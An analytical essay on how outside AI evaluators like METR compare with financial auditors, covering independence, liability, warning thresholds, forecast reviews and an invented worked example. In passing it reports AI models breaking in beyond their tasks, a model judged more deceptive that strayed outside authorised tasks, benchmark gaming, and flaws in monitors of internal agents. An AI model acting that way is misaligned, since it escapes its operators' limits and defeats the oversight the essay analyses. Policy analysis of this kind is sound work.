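In its coverage of the November assessment, AP (2026) described METR as an independent monitoring group. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected that description. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also points out that free tokens are worth money, and that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

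Curi reports similar concerns about OpenAI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluating their models.

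METR's best answer to the charge of leniency is the criticism it has published, which an evaluator that wanted only to please developers would have withheld. In May it called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in November it wrote that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold the company thought it had not reached. METR has also announced that its staff found new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents.

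METR has criticised evidence, methods and thresholds in its reviews of Anthropic's risk cases, but in all five reviews so far it has agreed with the overall rating of catastrophic risk. Disagreement with that rating is probably the verdict Anthropic would least like to receive. The ratings may have been right, but an evaluator reluctant to disagree with them could have produced the same record, and five reviews are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

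Research on auditors suggests that the friendships deserve more attention than the tokens. Auditors showed little sign of being more lenient with clients that paid more, but Lennox's 2005 study linked personal ties to more clean opinions. METR's contacts could make a researcher hesitate to embarrass a friend, but they could also help the researcher know which questions to ask.

The objections about staff and authority are stronger. About two and a half full-time staff worked on the November assessment for eleven weeks, which is roughly six months of work for one person. Gyges contrasts METR's total staff of about 35 with the thousands who work at Anthropic. Even an impartial team of that size could not examine most of the company. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The new terms, published a month after that criticism, protect what METR writes while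 it is there but do not oblige Anthropic to continue the arrangement. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### What a mistake would cost an evaluator

Under the auditor's cost rule, the threshold for a warning depends on how much a false alarm would harm the assessor compared with a missed failure. METR has no fee to lose, but a false alarm could lead to a loss of access and make its next warning less credible. METR lists only five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A large audit firm can lose one client among thousands, but an evaluator shut out of one of these companies would be unable to examine a large part of its subject. The studies that found little favouritism towards important audit clients are therefore not very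 reassuring about AI evaluators.

An evaluator that missed a catastrophe would lose its reputation and probably its donors. Whether it would also be sued is unclear. Investors who relied on a company's accounts can sue its auditor under securities law, but people harmed by an AI model that an evaluator had rated as low risk appear to have no equivalent right. They could try an ordinary negligence claim, but would first have to persuade a court that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. No court seems to have decided such a case.

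Even clear liability would have a limited effect, because an evaluator can't pay more than it has. If a catastrophe did $100 billion of damage and a court took all $71 million of METR's new commitments, the money would cover less than 0.1 per cent of the harm. Suppose the public would want a warning about any model with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. An evaluator would choose that threshold out of self-interest only if a missed catastrophe hurt it 999 times as much as a false alarm. Liability limited to its own assets might not create that large a difference, so much would depend on how much the evaluator cared about harm to others.

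Many evaluators care about the risk of catastrophe from AI, which could lead them to warn too readily. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about this risk. An evaluator who warned too readily would seldom be proved wrong, because a developer that takes a warning seriously may never release the model.

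The research on lawsuits against auditors showed that auditors respond to the penalties they face, and there is no obvious reason AI evaluators would be different. But we can't infer from it which way evaluators currently lean. Evaluators can also yield to pressure slightly more easily than auditors can, because their wording isn't standardized. An auditor must either include the warning or leave it out, whereas an evaluator can write "plausible" instead of "likely".

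### How developers have responded

The clearest effect of outside reviews has been that developers changed their documents. After reviewing two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, METR expected the company to update the public version in line with the later one. METR also reviewed two versions of the argument about automated research that it criticised in May. Both times it published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the versions differed. An audit client may also correct its accounts after the auditor objects, but outsiders normally see only the final version.

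A developer can improve its report without making its model safer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judges separately whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning supports its claims, and whether METR agrees with those claims. Anthropic could improve on the first two by rewriting the report, without changing the model. However, preparing for a review can uncover new facts. Anthropic discovered the January break-in by Opus 4.6 because its staff were gathering transcripts for METR.

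Developers have also added safeguards, but the clearest examples followed incidents and internal tests. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company made in the month after it disclosed the first break-ins. The company attributed the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Before the disclosure, Anthropic had already described both faults in the documents it publishes with new models, but those findings had not been enough to prevent the break-ins.

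Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Cotra notes that both companies also said they had slowed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety.

In August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the model met the critical threshold in its own safety framework, and that it planned a limited release. OpenAI says it added protections including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model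 does, and an alignment test that can block internal use.

OpenAI then went further and dropped the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

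OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and no outside evaluator is known to have asked for it. The closest parallel at Tarnbrook, the imaginary refrigerator maker, would be managers who cancel a new refrigerator, without the auditor's involvement, after their own engineers find that it overheats.

The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of an unfavourable verdict from its own staff. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if its staff considered a model safe but an outside evaluator did not. Managers may trust their own tests more, and they can change their own standards without anyone else's agreement.

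Timing may be part of the explanation, because OpenAI shelved the model about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when another incident would have been especially damaging. Just after Enron, auditors likewise gave going-concern warnings to more of the companies that went bankrupt, but they returned to their earlier practice within a few years. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so it may have both raised its standards and produced a worse model. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). A longer record would show whether OpenAI remains this strict, but only if outsiders also learn about models it released despite poor test results.

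### Responses that critics fear

A developer whose model fails a test can train it to behave better or, perhaps unintentionally, only to score better on the test. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks. Cotra does not accuse any of them of cheating, but she writes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught their models to game the benchmarks.

Repeated testing could make a pass less reliable even if everyone is honest. Suppose an alignment test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, and a developer keeps adjusting a dangerous model until a version passes. If the adjustments never fix the underlying fault and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A test that can block a model, like the one OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Astra, is useful the first time, but a pass on the fifth attempt is much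 weaker evidence that the model is safe. Readers would need to know how many versions had failed and what the developer changed between them. Auditors don't have quite this problem, because a company can't rehearse an audit hundreds of times beforehand.

Critics also worry that a developer will replace a strict evaluator with a more agreeable one. There is no documented case of a leading developer dropping an outside evaluator because of an unfavourable verdict, and Anthropic gave METR much more access after the harsh review in May. This evidence only slightly weakens the worry, because keeping an evaluator, like keeping an auditor, can also be opinion shopping if the developer expects a replacement to be stricter. Lennox could test for opinion shopping in Britain because he had many companies and standard opinions to compare, but AI evaluation has few developers and no standard verdicts.

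A developer could shop for a favorable AI evaluator without switching. If it works with four assessors, it could ask the strictest one about biological weapons and a more lenient one about deception, without dropping any of them. It could also use evaluators with limited rights to publish and release only the results it liked. American listed companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. AI developers have no general duty to do the same, so if a developer quietly let an agreement lapse, the public might notice only when the evaluator's reports stopped appearing.

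## What evaluators could issue: findings, reviews, warnings or forecasts

Redactions damage some kinds of statement more than others. If a company deletes the paragraph after a test score, the score still means the same thing, but an overall judgment of risk may lose the reasons that made it believable. The kind of statement an evaluator issues therefore matters, as do its terms of access. An evaluator could publish only findings about the present, check whether the developer kept its commitments, review the developer's own forecast, issue a warning when the risk passes a set threshold, or publish its own probability that a defined event will happen within a set period.

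| Output | What the evaluator must know | Who judges the future | How others could score it | Going-concern problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only | What happened in the tests | Whoever reads the report | Repeat the tests | Avoids false alarms, but readers may take silence for approval |
| Compliance check | What the developer promised and what it did | Whoever wrote the commitments | Repeat the check | Avoids prediction, but a pass can look like a promise of safety |
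| Forecast review | The developer's data, reasoning and assumptions | The developer, while the evaluator judges the assumptions | See which assumptions later fail | Inherits dependence on management's account |
| Threshold warning | Which side of the threshold the risk is on | The evaluator | Compare warnings with outcomes | Inherits false alarms, missed failures and reluctance to warn |
| Probability with a horizon | Every serious route to the event, and how likely each is | The evaluator | Score the probabilities against outcomes | Avoids vague wording, but can still change the outcome |

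### Findings and compliance checks

An evaluator who publishes only findings has to understand the test and describe it accurately. Anyone with the same access can repeat the work, and a correct count remains correct even if a disaster follows. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came close to publishing only findings. Cotra, who worked on it, writes that a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can, although METR did not share its prompts or code.

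Evaluators who leave out the verdict still make judgments, because they decide which dangers to test for. If they spend three weeks testing for cyberattacks and one day for sabotage of safety research, they have made a judgment about the future, even if they never write it down. Unless they list what they did not test, readers may assume that untested dangers are small.

In a compliance check, the evaluator compares what a developer does with its promises, a law or a standard. Whoever wrote the promise, law or standard has already decided how much protection it gives. Suppose Tarnbrook, the imaginary refrigerator maker, had promised its bank to keep at least $5 million in cash. It had $6 million on 31 March, so it would have passed, even though it was due to run out of money six months later.

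Compliance checks also favour vague promises. A developer that promises to review every alert within a day can fail by reviewing one alert late, while one that promises "appropriate" monitoring is hard to fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* would limit this problem by having auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more broadly that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk and protect AI companies more than people.

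### How auditors review a company's own forecast

Accountants already have an international standard for examining forecasts, ISAE 3400, which is separate from the one on going concern. A company selling shares, for example, may publish a profit forecast that investors want an accountant to examine. ISAE 3400 began as ISA 810, and the IAASB's 2021 handbook lists it among engagements other than audits and reviews of past accounts.

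Under ISAE 3400, a forecast is based on what management expects to happen, while a projection is based on hypothetical assumptions, such as a new factory that the company may never build. The accountant checks where the data came from, whether management has left out an important assumption, and whether the figures follow from the assumptions. The accountant focuses most on assumptions that could greatly change the result. Management confirms in writing that it is responsible for all the assumptions.

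In the report, the accountant normally writes only that nothing has come to light to suggest that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. The accountant gives a firmer opinion that management has properly prepared the forecast from those assumptions. The accountant gives no opinion on whether the forecast will come true, and cautions that actual results will probably differ, perhaps by a lot. If even one significant assumption in a forecast lacks a reasonable basis, the accountant must give an adverse opinion or withdraw.

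Countries differ in how much assurance an accountant may give on a forecast's assumptions. The AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, permits only limited assurance on them, though it permits either limited or reasonable assurance on historical figures. American accountants can give a positive opinion that the assumptions provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 301*, the company remains responsible for the forecast even if the accountant helped to identify the assumptions or assemble the figures. Giving assurance is difficult because forward-looking financial information is "highly subjective", according to *Examination on Prospective Financial Information*, by the accounting firm BDO.

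The American standard exempts some forecasts used in legal disputes, where each side can challenge the other's figures. The exemption does not cover forecasts for people who cannot challenge the figures, such as creditors whose agreement the company needs for a reorganisation plan. Readers of a redacted risk report are in a similar position to those creditors.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further than ISAE 3400 allows. An accountant who found the evidence as weak as METR did in May would probably have given only an adverse opinion. METR reviewed Anthropic's forecast and also made its own forecast of the risk.

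Outsiders can score a forecast review by checking each assumption, without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, Anthropic based its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons on the assumption that a filter was working, but the filter was faulty. A reviewer who had called that assumption unsupported would have deserved credit once the fault was discovered.

The main weakness of a forecast review is its dependence on the developer. A reviewer who works through Anthropic's eight pathways to harm may not think of others. METR acknowledged after its first review that it had taken many claims on good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's.

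### Setting a threshold for warnings

A warning takes less precision than a forecast, because the evaluator has to decide only whether the risk is above a certain level. Somebody must choose that level, however, which means deciding how much risk is acceptable. The rule for when a self-interested auditor would issue a warning can be rewritten with the public's costs:

warn if chance of catastrophe > cost of a needless delay ÷ (cost of a needless delay + cost of a catastrophe)

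If a needless delay to a model costs the public $2 billion and a catastrophe costs $500 billion, a warning is justified when the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.4 per cent. If the delay costs $20 billion, perhaps because the model would have sped up medical research, the threshold rises to about 3.8 per cent. Both figures assume that a warning always leads to a delay and that the delay prevents the catastrophe. Evaluators know more than most people about the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no special authority on what a delay would cost the public. It would be better for a regulator to set the threshold, much as standard-setters chose the phrase "substantial doubt" for auditors.

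If the threshold for issuing a warning is low, many warnings will look wrong. If every model that received a warning had a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, on average 249 out of 250 would cause none. It would help if evaluators stated in each warning how unlikely the event was, which auditors' standard wording does not do.

Standard wording would make it harder for an evaluator to soften a warning under pressure, but it would also rule out mixed verdicts like METR's in May.

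### Giving a probability

To publish a useful probability, an evaluator has to define the event, the horizon and any conditions, which makes the result harder to misread than a rating of "low". It also has to consider every important step from the model's abilities to the harm, including routes the developer has ignored. The methods for doing this are immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews five research traditions and draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out the questions the field still has to answer.

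A forecast can also change what happens, as a going-concern opinion can. An evaluator can partly address this by giving one probability for release as planned and another for release after a specified fix. The developer then learns how much the fix is likely to help, and readers know whether each figure assumes the developer will make the fix. Outsiders can score only the forecast for the path the developer takes, and for a catastrophe even that would take far too long to be useful.

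Numbers also make it easier to see how far evaluators disagree. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to use several evaluators and let them publish how their conclusions differ. Three evaluators who all call a risk "low" might put it at 0.2, 0.6 and 3 per cent. Publishing those estimates would show readers that the highest is fifteen times the lowest.

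### Confidence levels and expiry dates

Whatever an evaluator issues, readers need to know how thoroughly the evaluator investigated and how long the conclusion will stay valid. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposes ways to convey both. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system, while at the higher levels they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

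Brundage and his co-authors describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would involve more access and less reliance on their own statements. They do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

The levels measure confidence in the audit, not how dangerous the model is. An AAL-2 audit might provide good evidence that a model is dangerous, while an AAL-1 audit might provide weaker evidence that another is safe. Readers who see "Level 1" beside "low risk" could easily confuse the two scales.

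Brundage and his co-authors also warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding is valid, and the finding to expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance, do extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and continuously monitor fast-changing systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

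Going-concern opinions don't expire in this way. If Tarnbrook's bank had agreed to an extension in March and withdrawn it in May, readers could still have found a clean opinion in the latest annual accounts months later.

An expiry condition is useful only if people can tell when it applies. A verdict that lapses if the developer changes its monitoring system would be easier to check than METR's six-month verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which assumed no "trend break". Broad conditions could also let evaluators avoid ever being wrong by claiming that a verdict had lapsed just before the trouble started. To prevent this, evaluators should announce each lapse as it happens and keep the old verdict public, so that others can score it for the period when it was in force.

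### Whether evaluators should judge the future at all

Before a developer releases a model, somebody has to judge what is likely to happen afterward. If evaluators publish only findings, an executive at the company will usually make that judgment, and the executive may know less about the tests than the evaluators do and has more to gain from the release. Evaluators with deep access may be the only outsiders who can make the judgment well.

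Evaluators may also be the only people who can tell the public what confidential evidence implies. Anthropic wants its evaluators to publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" because it can't share some information itself, either because it is commercially sensitive or because it could help malicious actors. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a similar argument and adds that much of the confidential detail takes an expert to interpret. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment, but METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. If METR had been limited to findings, the public would have learned much less.

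Readers may also mistake silence for approval. In accounting, this problem is part of the expectations gap between auditors and the public. Researchers usually trace the gap to three causes: people expect things that no auditor could deliver, standards require too little, and some auditors do not meet the standards. AI evaluators are exposed to all three. News that a respected group has tested a model can sound like an endorsement, even if the group published only scores. Disclaimers may not solve this, since auditors' disclaimers have not closed the gap.

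The opposing case begins with the state of the science. Cotra calls the study of how humanity might lose control of AI "nascent", and notes that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks the evidence does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that outside investigators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports widespread questions about the state of evaluation science and the field's independence.

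A verdict, such as a one-word rating, can hide weak evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic in May would have done so if METR had published it alone. In November, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

Cotra argues that publishing the evidence would also help the field develop safety standards. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share detailed safety methods privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the companies could take part too. A catastrophe would harm them, but they have much less to gain from rapid development, so they would probably favour a different balance between safety and speed.

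Waiting for better science can take decades. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, notes that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, probably about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. She compares scientific norms to court rules, which exclude some informative evidence, such as rumours, so that people with different starting beliefs can accept the result. She therefore has some sympathy for critics who consider estimates of existential risk from AI too unreliable for policy, though she strongly disagrees with them about the risk itself. But the Arrhenius example also supports the case for forecasts, because developers release new models several times a year and can't wait decades for agreement.

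The two sides are closer than they appear, because Cotra wants evaluators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions but doesn't ask them to stop reaching conclusions. It is harder to decide what evaluators should do when a company won't let them publish the evidence. *Our approach to risk assessment*, an October 2026 post, describes METR's policy. As METR applied the policy in November, it could tell readers whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow redactions only to protect specific interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and would put a time limit on the process.

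METR's disclosures help readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but not whether the secret evidence is good. Evaluators don't yet have a track record that could make up for this, so a verdict based on secret evidence deserves less weight than the same verdict based on published evidence.

### What the law requires of assessors

Current rules mostly leave the forecast to the developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their own assessment of catastrophic risk. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. Evaluators could use those thresholds to define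 the event they forecast.

Illinois goes further on outside assessment. SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an audit can consist entirely of compliance checks, so requiring one does not guarantee an independent estimate of risk.

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks, in numbers or words, and to decide whether those risks are acceptable. They also agree to have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators supply test results, and the developer remains responsible for the overall estimate.

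### One invented model, five verdicts

Penhallow, an imaginary developer, plans to release a model called Osier on 1 March. The danger is a cyberattack that uses Osier and does more than $1 billion of damage by 31 August. Penhallow estimates a 20 per cent chance that a skilled group will seriously attempt such an attack, a 5 per cent chance that the group will then get past Osier's safeguards, and a 10 per cent chance that the attack will then do that much damage. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.1 per cent.

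An outside evaluator gives 60 skilled testers a week each to get past the safeguards, and 18 succeed. The evaluator therefore replaces Penhallow's estimate of 5 per cent with 30 per cent, which raises the overall estimate to 0.6 per cent. The regulator in this example requires a warning above 0.5 per cent. The evaluator also checks whether Penhallow has kept its promise to review every serious safety alert within 24 hours.

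| Output | What the evaluator would write |
|---|---|
| Findings only | "Sixty testers each spent a week trying to get past Osier's safeguards against cyberattacks, and 18 succeeded. We did not test whether Osier would attack anyone on its own initiative." |
| Compliance check | "Penhallow promised to review every serious alert within 24 hours. It did so for 188 of the 200 alerts we sampled, so it has not kept this commitment." |
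| Forecast review | "Penhallow's calculation is correct, and we found no reason to reject its assumptions about attackers or damage. Its assumption that the safeguards will fail 5 per cent of the time has no reasonable basis, because 30 per cent of our testers got past them. We therefore do not support the forecast of 0.1 per cent. We give no opinion on whether such an attack will happen." |
| Threshold warning | "In our judgment, the risk from releasing Osier as planned is above the regulator's limit of 0.5 per cent. Most models that receive this warning will not cause such an attack." |
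| Probability with a horizon | "If Penhallow releases Osier as planned, we estimate a 0.6 per cent chance of such an attack by 31 August, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 3 per cent. If Penhallow first blocks the methods that most of our successful testers used, we estimate 0.2 per cent. Both estimates lapse if Penhallow changes the model or makes it available for download." |

A reader who saw only the compliance check would probably worry about the late alert reviews, which do not affect the 0.6 per cent estimate. If the regulator had set its limit at 1 per cent, the evaluator would not have issued a warning, even though its estimate was six times Penhallow's.

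If no such attack had happened by the end of August, that would favour Penhallow's estimate over the evaluator's by only about 1.005 to 1. Penhallow's records of how often users got past the safeguards would be much better evidence of who was right about the 5 per cent.
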